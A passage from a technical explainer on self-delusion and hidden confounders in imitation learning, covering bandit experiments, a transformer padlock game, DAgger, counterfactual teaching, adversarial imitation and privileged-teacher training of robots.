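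Under this rule, whether a task is safe to clone depends on the evidence available to the learner at each step, not on how hard the task is. Even an easy task is unsafe to clone when the expert is confident and the feedback is vague, while a hard task can be safe if the feedback is clear. The rule also helps explain why the problem can go unnoticed in testing, since it would not show up in a benchmark where the observations reveal the relevant facts.

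The rule also doesn't depend on the learner seeing rewards. In Swamy and colleagues' version, the learner gets only the noisy plus or minus and uses it only to work out which expert to copy. They also prove that training on the learner's own sequences corrects the error, under conditions that the simulated robots will illustrate.

### Do trained networks behave like the formulas?

The bandit learners described so far applied Bayes' rule exactly, using known probabilities. A neural network trained by behavioural cloning is not given this rule and might have learned a cruder or safer one.

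Vuorio and colleagues tested this directly by training a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict the expert's pulls in 100-step episodes. To rule out errors from a small dataset, they generated fresh demonstrations for every training update, and they repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. On the expert's own episodes, the network gave the best arm almost the same probability as the exact conditional policy at each step, although its training did not specify that a hidden variable existed. When the network chose the arms itself, it still followed the conditional policy closely, and so it performed much worse than the expert even though it had learned to predict the expert's actions well.

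Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can also learn to infer hidden causes from prediction alone. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny models, each with about 4,000 parameters, on shuffled groups of three symbols. One symbol in each group was a cause with two possible values, and the other two were effects that matched the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. When a model had seen an effect but not yet the cause, its internal state contained a direction that tracked which value of the cause was more likely. When the researchers pushed the internal state along this direction, the predictions for the cause and the other effect shifted together as Bayes' rule requires.

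This structure is close to that of the bandit, where a hidden best arm influences both a pull and a payout. The inference was only approximate for combinations that the researchers withheld from training, where two agreeing effects counted for less than they should have. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results do not carry over directly to large models.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied records of interacting artificial agents, where each agent's actions are the other's observations. A transformer trained to predict such a record kept a separate belief about the internal state of each agent. A linear readout of the network explained at least 99.2% of the variation in these beliefs. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule prescribes for the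 new belief. This editing worked less well for some other processes, and all of the models were small and trained on synthetic data.

The match is looser in text that resembles ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write documents while a hidden variable with eight possible values influenced its word choices, changing value about every twenty tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on these documents, learned to track the variable. A linear readout of its internal state identified the current value for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how each value affected the writing. A second transformer, trained on documents without the hidden variable, also beat chance, so part of the score reflects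 features that ordinary text shares.

In all three studies the transformers only predicted sequences, so none of the experiments shows a transformer latching. They make latching plausible, because a network that infers a hidden cause from symbols can be expected to treat symbols it produced itself as evidence too. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, offer a precise way to describe what such a network has learned. They distinguish a model of the environment, which predicts observations for any actions supplied, from a model of the joint record, which predicts the actions and observations that a particular agent and its environment produce together. A network trained on demonstrations learns a model of the joint record.

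Their example is a hidden coin that the agent can either toss again or leave alone, with a noisy reading after each step. The longer the agent leaves the coin alone, the more certain it can become of how the coin landed, so tracking its beliefs requires infinitely many degrees of belief. If the recorded agent always tosses again after one or two steps, a model of the record needs only a handful. Such a model can predict the record perfectly and still lack the degrees of belief that a player would need after waiting ten steps.

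Training a transformer on different data can move it towards the interventional belief. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (2023) learns from histories of pulls and rewards, each labelled with the best arm. These histories can come from a player who pulls at random. The player's choices then carry no information about which arm is best, so the network can learn this only from the rewards. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result is exactly Thompson sampling.

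*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds in practice. If a network computes a Bayesian belief in these bandits, its choices should not change when the same pulls and rewards are reordered, or when an arm's individual rewards are replaced with others that have the same total. Across 5,000 simulated bandits per test, the network's choices shifted systematically in every test. Changing the architecture so that it ignored order did not help with the replaced rewards.

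The researchers also added a reward prediction to the network and let it continue a history with actions and rewards it generated itself. A true Bayesian's belief may change in any one continuation, but its average across continuations should stay the same. In the icy-road example, the estimated probability of a dry road passes this test because it rises to 0.9 or falls to 0.1 equally often, so its average stays at 0.5. Two versions of the network failed the test in nearly all settings, so the data they generated pushed their choices in a consistent direction.

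With 5,000 samples, these tests can detect even very small deviations if they are systematic, so failing them does not mean that a deviation is large. One version failed both tests but performed almost as well as Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards. A network can therefore infer well enough to avoid latching, or to latch, without computing exact probabilities. The log-odds condition assumes exact updating, so for a trained network it indicates only roughly where latching begins.

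## A padlock whose last switches only the expert can set

The transformers in the studies above only predicted sequences, but Douglas and colleagues trained one on an expert's moves in a padlock game and then let it play. Their stock-trader example has only one decision, whereas in the padlock game the player makes a series of moves and learns after each one whether the lock has opened.

### Fifteen switches

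The padlock has 15 two-position switches, which start in random positions. The player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens as soon as all 15 match a secret code. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the other five are set at random each time. The experts know the whole code and flip only the switches that are wrong, so they need at most 15 moves. Each recording lists the starting positions, the switches the expert flipped and a final symbol for success, but not the code.

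The learner was a small three-layer transformer trained for 2,000 steps to predict the next symbol in these recordings. It can learn the ten fixed positions because experts always leave those switches in the same state. It can't use one game to predict the other five positions in the next. Within a game, though, it can infer them from the expert's moves, since any switch the expert has flipped is now in the right position.

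### Certain after a single pass

The paper's appendix describes a smaller version with three fixed switches and three unknown ones. Suppose the fixed switches are already set correctly and the unknown ones start at 000. A model that flips them in turn tries 000, 100, 110 and 111. The table below gives the chance that each combination opens the lock, assuming all eight codes are equally likely and experts work through the switches in order.

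| Combination | Codes that fit an expert's flips so far | Chance of opening, expert plays | Codes not yet ruled out for other players | Chance of opening, player without the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 8 | 1/8 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 100 | 4 | 1/4 | 7 | 1/7 |
| 110 | 2 | 1/2 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |

An expert who flips the first switch shows that the code starts with 1, which leaves four codes. Flipping the second switch leaves 110 and 111, and flipping the third leaves only 111. Someone watching an expert should therefore be certain that the third flip opens the lock. According to Douglas and colleagues, the model predicts success at this point with a probability close to 100%, even when the flips were its own. But its own flips carry no information about the code. The only evidence is that three combinations failed, so the true chance is 1 in 5. The gap is wider in the full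 game, where the model predicts success after flipping all five unknown switches in turn, although the true chance is 1 in 27.

If the lock stays shut, the model is in the same position as the box player who finds a frog. No expert finishes a pass with the lock still closed, so the recordings contain no example of what to do next. A player with correct beliefs would keep flipping switches. Four more flips from 111 reach the remaining codes, 101, 001, 011 and 010, so a player who keeps going always opens the small lock within seven flips.

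### Results before and after retraining

Douglas and colleagues next had the trained model play its own games, then trained it on them for another 2,000 steps. They kept the games in which the lock stayed shut and labelled them as failures. A symbol at the start of each sequence gave the outcome, and they set it to success to prompt the model for winning moves. For comparison, they trained another model from scratch for 4,000 steps on games of random moves.

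They measured the model's false certainty, or delusion, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probability that the next symbol would be success and the true probability. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two agree.

```
D(p ‖ q)  =  Σ p(x) × log [ p(x) / q(x) ]
```

The paper's formal definition applies this formula to actions, comparing a policy that has the hidden information with a model that lacks it. The experiment applies it to the prediction that the lock will open.

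| Training | Delusion measure | Games in which the lock opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's games | 1.3863 | 16.28% |
| Expert's games, then the model's own | 0.1773 | 17.05% |
| Random games only | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining cut the delusion measure almost eightfold but barely changed the success rate. The paper does not give the number of games, but its three percentages match 1,667, 1,746 and 5 successes in 10,240 games. If that number is right, retraining added 79 successes, or about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be luck. The appendix says that the retrained model is generally more likely to open the lock because it can learn to try more combinations, but these figures are weak evidence for that.

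The two columns may come from different versions of the game. The success rates fit the version with 15 switches. A player who knows the ten fixed positions and flips each of the other five once tries 6 of 32 combinations, which opens the lock 18.75% of the time, or less often if the player skips some switches. In the six-switch version, which has three unknown switches, one full pass would succeed half the time. But the paper explains how it calculated the delusion measure only for the six-switch version, and it does not say which version produced the reported values. The version can't be determined from the values either. With p as the model's prediction and q as the truth, a model scores 1.3863 when it is certain of an event whose true chance is 1 in 4. At the end of the first pass, a fully certain model would score 1.61 in the six-switch version and 3.30 in the 15-switch version.

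The model trained from scratch scores about as poorly as a blind pass over all 15 switches, which would try only 16 of 32,768 combinations. Random games almost never succeed, so the model had hardly any winning moves to learn from. The comparison shows how much a model can learn about the ten fixed switches from the expert's recordings, and Douglas and colleagues give this as their reason for starting with those recordings. The model learns the structure of the task from demonstrations and then needs less data of its own to lose the delusion.

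In the six-switch version, the training loss, which measures prediction error, settled at a higher value on the model's own games than on the expert's. This is expected, because it is harder to predict whether a flip will open the lock when the player doesn't know the code. A developer who watched only the loss might have thought that retraining made the model worse.

### Why the model's own games are free of the confounder

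The paper's proof that retraining removes the delusion starts with a game of one move. Let θ again be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. A model that learns the frequencies in a set of games perfectly will predict:

```
Expert's games:   P(o | a)  =  Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ) × P(a | θ) / P(a)

Model's games:    P(o | a)  =  Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ)           since P(a | θ) = P(a)
```

The sums run over all values of θ. The ratio P(a | θ) / P(a) compares how often the player takes action a when the hidden fact is θ with how often the player takes it overall. For an informed trader who buys, the ratio is 2 if the stock is about to rise and 0 if it is about to fall, so every recorded purchase makes a profit. The model can't tell the two cases apart, so its ratio is 1 in both, and half of its purchases lose money. When the ratio is 1, the formula is the same as for P(o | do(a)). Ordinary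 training on the model's own games therefore gives the interventional prediction, even though it still only fits frequencies.

The same argument holds for several moves. The model chooses each move using only the visible history h, so P(a | θ, h) equals P(a | h). This means that only the lock's response, and not the move itself, can change the belief about θ.

In the small padlock game, suppose the model plays 800 games from 000, with each code coming up 100 times, and always flips the switches in order. The lock is open from the start in 100 games, opens after the first flip in another 100, and opens after the second in another 100. The model makes the third flip in the remaining 500 games, and the lock opens in 100 of them. The recorded frequency is therefore 1 in 5, which is the true chance. Retraining may change how the model plays, but this chance is the same for any player who has tried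 these three combinations without knowing the code. In principle, one round of retraining is enough, provided it covers the situations the model will meet.

### What retraining requires

Nobody has to know the code for this remedy, so it doesn't need the expert labelling that Ortega and colleagues rely on. But the result of each game must come from a real lock or a faithful simulation. If the model wrote the results itself, it would record a success after almost every third flip, and retraining on those results would make it falsely certain again. Ortega and colleagues likewise warn that training a language model on its own text, with no outside correction, only confirms its delusions.

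The code must also be new in each game and independent of the model's moves. If every retraining game used the code 101, the model would learn 101 and do badly on a lock with a different code. This is easy to arrange with a real padlock but harder for the stock trader, whose purchases might move the price, and harder still where each trial is expensive or dangerous.

Mixing the expert's games back in brings back part of the error. If we add 800 expert games from the same starting position to the 800 above, we get 100 more games in which the player flips all three switches, and the lock opens in all 100. The third flip then succeeds in 200 of 600 games, so the model would predict a 1 in 3 chance of success when its own chance is 1 in 5. A label showing who played each game would let the model distinguish the expert's games from the others.

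Starting a sequence with the symbol for success can also bring back the false certainty. If the model's games all ended after the third flip, the lock would have opened on that flip in every game labelled a success that got that far. A model prompted for success would again expect 111 to open the lock. This is an instance of Ortega and colleagues' objection to conditioning on a goal. The effect disappears if the games continue until the lock opens, because every game then has the same label. Douglas and colleagues do not say whether the prompt was present when they measured the delusion.

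### Why better beliefs opened few extra locks

A correct belief helps only if it leads to better moves. In the padlock game, once the ten known switches are right, every flip that leads to an untried combination is equally likely to open the lock. A player who knows that the chance is 1 in 27 therefore can't choose a better flip than one who expects certain success. The informed player gains an advantage after the first pass, by continuing to try. A model that never made a second pass could not exceed 18.75%, however accurate its beliefs, and its own games would contain no second passes to learn from. The reported success rates are consistent with this explanation, but the paper does not describe the retrained model's moves in enough detail to confirm it.

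A general theory points the same way. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studied what happens when a model imitates only the moves from successful games. He proved that, if the imitation is exact, the success rate can't fall. The size of the improvement depends on how much the choice of move matters:

```
Relative gain from the next move  =  ( standard deviation of the success rate across moves  /  its mean )²
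```

Both the standard deviation and the mean weight each move by how often the original player made it. If every available move has the same chance of success, the gain is zero. In Russo's example, two slot-machine arms pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A player who chooses at random wins half the time. After imitating its own successes, it chooses the better arm with probability 0.505, raising its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so one round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap.

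The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect learning, so it can't predict the 17.05% in the padlock game. But it does show that a small gain isn't evidence that retraining went wrong. It also suggests a way to estimate the gain without running new games. The gain equals a measure of how far the retrained policy has moved from the original, so a developer can compare the two policies on the successful games already recorded.

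Russo also warns against confusing the situations in successful games with those a model meets when it copies the successful moves. Some games succeed through luck, such as when the code happened to be 110, and a model that copies their moves won't necessarily have the same luck. In a deterministic environment, luck plays no part and the two sets of situations are the same. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes a practical safeguard for training language models on their own best runs. The method first looks for sequences of actions that reliably score well, then selects the best run that follows one of them, so a single lucky guess isn't enough to make a strategy look good.

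### Misjudging one's own later moves

Douglas and colleagues describe another error that retraining corrects, predictor-policy incoherence. The model's predictions are wrong about who will make the later moves, which can occur even when nothing in the environment is hidden. In their example, a game with diamonds and hearts, three diamonds always win. Yet the model conditioned on winning starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because it chooses its first card as though one of the random players in its training data would finish the game.

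The confounder is the policy that chooses the later moves. When the recordings come from players of mixed ability, the first card is also evidence of which kind of player is playing. Suppose one player in ten always plays three diamonds and the rest play at random. More than four in five of those who start with a diamond are still random players, so a diamond start wins only 39% of the time, compared with 50% for a heart. Conditioned on winning, the model starts with a diamond 49% of the time, even though it would win every game it started that way.

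The model is too confident in the padlock game because it treats its own past moves as an expert's. It is too cautious in the card game, where it predicts that a worse player will take over and so avoids plans that need several good moves in a row.

According to *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025), the error is that a model conditioned on success chooses each move as if the recorded players, rather than the model itself, would make all the later choices. The paper gives the example of a mountain race with two trails. On the ridge trail, a runner always wins by taking the correct fork later and never wins otherwise. On the forest trail, a runner wins with probability 3/4 whatever they do next. The recorded runners choose at random and win half the time on the ridge, so the conditioned model takes the forest trail 60% of the time, even though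 it would always win on the ridge by choosing the correct fork.

This error takes longer to remove than the delusion. The chance that an untried code opens the lock doesn't depend on who is playing, but the value of a first move depends on the player's later moves, which change with every round of retraining. For games in which the player's moves fully determine what happens until the final reward, Karwowski and Douglas prove a result that amounts to the following, where k is the number of rounds:

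```
P(moves after k rounds)   ∝   P(moves by the original players) × P(win | moves)^k
```

The outcome is the same as selecting original players who made the same moves k times and won every time. In the mountain race, the probability of taking the ridge trail rises from 40% after one round to 47% after two and 54% after three, because repetition favours the reliable plan over one that wins only three times in four.

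Karwowski and Douglas also prove that, for a single fixed goal, a round of retraining never reduces the expected return, even in environments with chance events. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers related methods that let the user request different outcomes. With these methods, repeated retraining finds the best policy in deterministic environments but can end up with a worse one when chance plays a part.

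The noughts-and-crosses experiment supports the claim that play improves, but it does not show incoherence disappearing. Douglas and colleagues retrained the model only on games in which it moved first, yet its average score when moving second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68. They also measured the divergence between the model's play with and without a prompt to win, which should shrink to zero as incoherence disappears. When the model moved first, the divergence was 4.5 before retraining and 4.6 after two rounds. The theory predicts a decline only in the long run, so this result does not contradict it, but two rounds were too few to demonstrate the effect.

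Karwowski and Douglas later applied four rounds of retraining to each of 140 random decision problems, which had between 4 and 122 states and were small enough to calculate exactly. Within a problem, higher returns went with lower incoherence, with an average correlation of 0.98. They used no neural networks and suggest testing Decision Transformers as a natural next step. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the padlock experiment, so its evidence that retraining corrects a transformer's false beliefs is still limited to one small game.

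Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep these errors. A model that misjudges what it can control, or expects to make mistakes later, may be unable to carry out a harmful plan even if it can predict the actions of people who could. But their own results imply that this safeguard is fragile, because further training on the model's actions and their real consequences would tend to remove it, whether or not the developer intends it.

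## Simulated robots with a hidden target: asking the expert, exploring or matching behaviour

The padlock model could correct its beliefs by retraining on its own games because the lock showed whether each attempt had worked. A robot that learns by imitation usually has recordings of how the expert moved but no score, so it needs another source of correction. Researchers have asked the expert what it would have done in the learner's place, let the learner explore to find out how the hidden variable affects the environment, and rewarded the learner for behaviour that resembles the expert's. They tested these remedies on simulated robots from standard benchmarks, modified so that only the expert could see one important fact.

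### A cheetah, an ant and a lunar lander

Swamy and colleagues used the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, and a four-legged ant. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a random target speed, and the robot scores well by running at that speed. Vuorio and colleagues made the cheetah's task noisier, gave the ant a target location to run to, and added a lunar lander, a small spacecraft that must land using its engines.

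| Task | Only the expert knows | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, Swamy and colleagues | Target speed | A signal at each step: too slow or too fast |
| Ant, Swamy and colleagues | Target speed | No information for 200 steps, then the target speed |
| Cheetah, Vuorio and colleagues | Target speed | The same signal, but random 20% of the time |
| Ant, Vuorio and colleagues | Position of the goal | Noisy readings of the goal's direction and distance |
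| Lunar lander, Vuorio and colleagues | Whether the left and right engine controls are swapped | The craft's movements, with a random action in place of the chosen one 15% of the time |

In each task, the expert's movements reveal the hidden fact. An expert cheetah approaches its target speed smoothly, so if it is speeding up in a recording, it will probably keep speeding up. A cloned cheetah that speeds up by chance may likewise keep speeding up. The expert lander often repeats an action several times to correct its tilt, so a clone that starts with the wrong engine may keep firing it.

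### What five steps of history did

Swamy and colleagues trained behavioural cloning and DAgger in two versions, one that saw only the current state and one that also saw the last five steps. Cloning did poorly without history and, on average, even worse with it. DAgger's performance did not decline sharply with history, and by the end of the episode it predicted the expert's actions better with history than without. When the ant's target appeared at step 200, every method's error fell, and DAgger's fell the most. The experts scored 560 on the cheetah and 300 on the ant. The paper shows the learners' scores only as bars, averaged over four runs.

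The gap between cloning and DAgger in the earlier cheetah result may have come from ordinary covariate shift rather than a hidden confounder. When Vuorio and colleagues rebuilt the task with the accurate speed signal, cloning did as well as DAgger. They suspect that the earlier clones had trained on too few samples. An accurate signal at every step soon reveals the target, so the bandit results also suggest there would be little delusion here. Vuorio and colleagues therefore made the signal noisy in their own version.

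The late-reveal ant is more like the bandit, because for 200 steps the expert's movements are the only clues to the target in a recording. Vuorio and colleagues' ant has a different task, so their experiments neither confirm nor contradict that result.

### Eventual errors and the sum of all errors

Swamy and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far a learner can fall behind the expert. It concerns the gap between the expert's and the learner's average reward per step in a very long episode:

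```
On-policy (DAgger):              long-run average gap  ≤  H × ε_on(∞)

Off-policy (cloning):            long-run average gap  ≤  Σₜ [ ε_off(t) + δ_off(t) ]

On-policy (matching behaviour):  long-run average gap  ≤  ε_rew(∞)
```

ε_on(t) is the learner's error at step t of its own episodes, and ε_off(t) is its error at step t of the expert's episodes. Both measure how much worse the learner's action is than the expert's, using whichever permitted measure of value makes the difference largest. ε_rew(t) compares the rewards in the two sets of episodes in a similar way. The symbol ∞ marks the value an error settles to in the long run. The correction δ_off(t) accounts for how poorly the history substitutes for the hidden variable at step t, and H is the most reward the expert can lose in recovering from a single mistake.

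The on-policy gap depends only on the errors that remain in the end, while the off-policy bound adds up every error from the first step onwards, including the early ones that no learner can avoid.

The two boxes show why this matters. Suppose that the game has many rounds and the prize always goes back into the same box. The expert opens that box every time. Two learners each pick a box at random in the first round. From then on, one repeats its first pick forever, while the other switches if it finds a frog. If we count an error as the chance of picking a different box from the expert, the results are:

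| Learner | Errors in the expert's rounds | Errors in its own rounds | Long-run average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its pick | 1/2, 0, 0, 0, … | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, … | 1/2 |
| Switches after a frog | 1/2, 0, 0, 0, … | 1/2, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |

Both learners fit the recordings equally well because the expert never finds a frog. Each predicts the expert perfectly from the second round onwards, and each has off-policy errors that add up to 1/2. The learner that repeats its pick has a gap of 1/2, matching the sum of its errors, because it wins either every round or none. The other learner loses at most one prize. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that in some problems the off-policy error falls to zero but the gap remains as large as the sum of the errors. That sum is an upper limit on the gap, so cloning can do much better.

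For an on-policy learner to match the expert, the history must eventually reveal what the learner needs to know about the hidden variable. This fails in the bandit when the plus or minus signal is pure noise, and it can fail when the hidden variable keeps changing and each value leaves a trace for only one step. The learner must also be able to recover from its early mistakes. A wrong pull in the bandit loses one payout, but a crashed lander can't try again, so H may be as large as the whole episode. Some policy available to the learner must also be able to reduce the error to zero. Even then, the theorem guarantees only a good average over unlimited time, so it offers little assurance for a task that lasts 200 steps.

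### Asking the expert what it would have done

Ortega and colleagues derive a training procedure from the rule that a model's own actions are interventions. They call it counterfactual teaching. Each training episode goes as follows:

1. The environment draws a new value of the hidden variable and shows it only to the expert.
2. The learner gives a probability to each action that the expert might take next, then draws its own action from those probabilities.
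3. The expert names the action it would have taken, and training raises the probability that the learner gives to that action.
4. The environment responds to the learner's action, and the episode continues from there.

The training penalizes the learner only for giving the expert's action a low probability, not for the action the learner took. If the whole network trains end to end, the designer must also stop the error signal from flowing back through the learner's sampled action, so that the action is treated as set from outside.

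Counting labels in the five-armed bandit shows how this produces the interventional policy. Suppose that in 1,300 episodes the learner, with no information, pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. Arm 3 is the best arm in about 100 of them. The expert would pull it next in 60 of those 100 and in 120 of the other 1,200, so arm 3 makes up 14% of the labels. In 900 recordings where the expert pulled arm 3 first and got nothing, arm 3 is the best arm in 300, and the expert pulls it again in 240 of the 900, or 27%. These are the interventional and conditional probabilities calculated earlier. A network that only fits frequencies learns the 14% if the learner made the first pull and the 27% if the expert did.

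DAgger uses the same kind of label. It starts with a policy cloned from demonstrations, and after each round it adds the newly labelled situations to the dataset and trains again. Ross and colleagues designed it to address covariate shift, not hidden variables. Ortega and colleagues point out that in ordinary imitation, DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner's predictions become exact, but the advantage remains when there is a hidden variable.

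The drawback is that the expert has to stay available throughout training. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering a car in a racing game, with labels from a person, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with labels from a near-optimal planning program. A program can label millions of situations, but it is slow and expensive to have a person repeatedly say what they would do in situations they did not create.

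### Why stored recordings cannot replace the expert

Counterfactual teaching can use the recorded actions in existing demonstrations as the expert's labels only until the learner's action differs from the recorded one. If the expert pulled arm 1 in the recording and the learner pulls arm 3, the recording doesn't show what reward arm 3 would have given or what the expert would have done next.

Switching to another recording that begins with arm 3 doesn't help, because the hidden variable may be different there. Arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of recordings where the expert pulled it first, but in only 20% of episodes where an uninformed learner does. Continuing from such a recording would bring back the evidence the method is meant to remove. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a learner with only recordings needs assumptions about the hidden variable.

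Vuorio and colleagues prove that one set of assumptions is enough. The hidden variable must stay fixed within each demonstration, and there must be infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long and returning to every combination of state and action infinitely often. A single recording then shows everything about its own environment. By counting, one can work out how the environment responds to each action in recording i, written p̂ᵢ, and how the expert behaves there, written π̂ᵢ. The imitator weights each recording by how well its environment explains what the imitator has seen, then mixes the experts' behaviours accordingly:

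```
weight of recording i      ∝   Πₜ p̂ᵢ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)
probability of action a    =   Σᵢ (weight of recording i) × π̂ᵢ(a | s)
```

The weights leave out how likely the expert was to choose the imitator's past actions, because those actions are treated as interventions. In the bandit, the expert pulls every arm at least 10% of the time, so a long enough recording shows that one arm gives a reward on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. After an unrewarded pull of arm 3, each recording in which arm 3 is best gets a weight of 0.25 and every other recording gets 0.75. Since each of the five arms is best in a fifth of the recordings, this again gives the correct probability that arm 3 is best, 1/13.

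This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that recordings of the box game are never enough, because the expert there always opens the box with the prize and the recordings never show what is in the other one. Good experts tend to violate the theorem's condition because they avoid the mistakes whose consequences the learner would need to see. The assumption of a fixed hidden variable can also fail, as in Vuorio and colleagues' example of a long drive where a hidden factor affects only a short section of the road.

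They also describe a practical version for finite recordings. It fits a model of the environment to the demonstrations, generates artificial episodes from that model, and uses these to learn to infer the hidden variable. They expect this to be harder than learning when the learner can act in the real environment.

### Exploring first, then cloning

The method that Vuorio and colleagues tested does let the learner act, but the expert doesn't have to answer any questions. It has three parts: an inference model that turns a history into a belief about the hidden variable, a dynamics model that predicts the next state, and a policy that takes the current state and the inferred variable as inputs. Training repeats these steps:

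1. The current policy acts in the environment, where each episode has a new hidden variable.
2. The inference and dynamics models train on these episodes to predict what happens next.
3. The inference model estimates the hidden variable in each of the expert's stored recordings.
4. The policy trains by ordinary cloning to predict the expert's action from the state and that estimate.

The models in step 2 learn by maximising the following quantity, where b(t) is the belief after step t:

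```
log p(next state | state, action, inferred variable)   −   β × D( b(t) ‖ b(t−1) )
```

The first term rewards beliefs that help to predict how the environment responds. The second penalises changing the belief more than the new evidence requires, and β sets the strength of this penalty. It uses the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as the padlock study. Neither term rewards predicting the action, which here, as in the padlock model's own games, carries no evidence about the hidden variable.

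In the lander, for instance, the inference model can learn from exploration that a command tilts the craft one way if the controls are normal and the other way if they are swapped. It can then infer which layout the expert was using from the craft's movements in the expert's recordings. The policy then learns how to land with each layout. When it flies alone, it starts with an initial estimate of the layout and updates it based on how the craft responds, without treating its own choice of engine as evidence of the layout.

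The learner needs no reward, but it needs an environment where it can safely try things. It still clones a fixed set of demonstrations, so it can fail in situations the expert never reached.

### Matching the expert's behaviour

Adversarial imitation also replaces the expert's labels with practice in the environment. One part of the system, the critic, looks for a way to tell the learner's episodes from the expert's. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to make its episodes harder to distinguish. Swamy and colleagues write this contest as a game over a scoring function f, which the critic chooses:

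```
U(π, f)  =  average of f in the learner's episodes  −  average of f in the expert's episodes
```

The critic is trained to increase the difference, while the learner changes its policy π to reduce it. A cheetah that settles on the wrong speed gets "too slow" or "too fast" for hundreds of steps, which seldom happens to the expert. The critic can use that pattern to increase the difference, and the learner then has to change its behaviour to remove it. Cloning doesn't penalise the pattern, because it trains the policy without using the episodes the policy produces.

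Swamy and colleagues prove that if the learner and critic come within ε of an equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing its choice, the learner's long-run average gap is at most ε. The proof assumes that the conditions for on-policy learning hold. Such an equilibrium is hard to reach because the learner has to maximise a reward that changes whenever the critic does. Their robot experiments compared only cloning and DAgger, so they don't show whether the adversarial method reaches one in practice.

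### How the remedies compared

Vuorio and colleagues compared the methods on their three noisy tasks. As in their bandit experiment, they generated new expert demonstrations throughout training. They repeated each experiment with five or six random seeds and measured every method against an oracle, an imitator that trained the same way but could see the hidden variable. They report the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

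In all three tasks, naive cloning with a memory did much worse than the oracle, while DAgger quickly approached the oracle's performance. Exploring and then cloning clearly beat naive cloning in every task, matching DAgger on the lander and the cheetah and coming close on the ant. A single noisy reading doesn't reveal which way the ant should go, so it may start in the wrong direction. Vuorio and colleagues suggest that DAgger does better on the ant because the expert also shows the learner how to recover from such a start.

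The experiments tested adversarial imitation using its best-known version, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). GAIL beat naive cloning on the lander, though not the explore-and-clone method, and did worse than naive cloning on the cheetah and the ant, even though it collected four times as many episodes per training step as the other methods. It also failed in the bandit, where the expert pulls the best arm only 60% of the time. A policy that always takes the same action can maximise the reward that GAIL learns, so maximising it does not require the learner to vary its pulls as the expert does. These results come from a single implementation, but they show that the theoretical guarantee is hard to achieve in practice.

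The comparison supports the causal account better than the original cheetah result does. Cloning failed even with unlimited demonstrations, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failure, and the explore-and-clone method closed most of the gap without new expert labels. The evidence is still indirect, because matching DAgger's score doesn't prove that a network computes the interventional belief.

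### Privileged teachers in robotics

These experiments date from 2022 and used only simulated robots. Since then, training with an expert that has more information than the learner has become routine in robotics, and the expert is usually another neural network. A simulator can give this teacher policy exact positions, contact forces and terrain maps that no physical robot could measure. The teacher learns the task by reinforcement learning, and a student then learns to reproduce its actions from the robot's own sensors. *TAME-Nav* (2026) describes the approach as widely adopted for legged robots, and *MARCH* (2026) uses it to train humanoids to walk over sparse footholds.

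A network can easily label any number of situations, which removes the main obstacle to DAgger. In *VIRAL*, Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. The teacher had access to the location of everything, while the student had only a colour camera and measurements of its own body's state. During training, half of the simulated robots followed the teacher and half followed the student, and the teacher labelled the situations that both groups encountered. On the real robot, the student succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials without further training. A human operator with more than 1,000 hours of practice always succeeded, while one with about an hour succeeded 73% of the time.

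When all the simulated robots followed the teacher, which amounts to pure cloning, the training error fell quickly. But the policy could not correct its own mistakes and did poorly in a second simulator and on the real robot. Xue and colleagues also found that students with a history of past observations consistently beat those without one. Swamy and colleagues had found the reverse for cloning. Their theory suggests that the results may differ because the history in *VIRAL* came partly from the student's own behaviour.

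Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, tested whether more demonstrations could make up for the lack of on-policy data. Their robot arm pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target, but the arm often blocks its own camera. The teacher always knows where every object is. The student gets the partial camera view, its previous action and a plan the teacher made from one clear view at the start.

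| Who was acting when the teacher gave its labels | Number of labels | Success in 511 simulated test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Teacher | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Student | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Teacher, then student for three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

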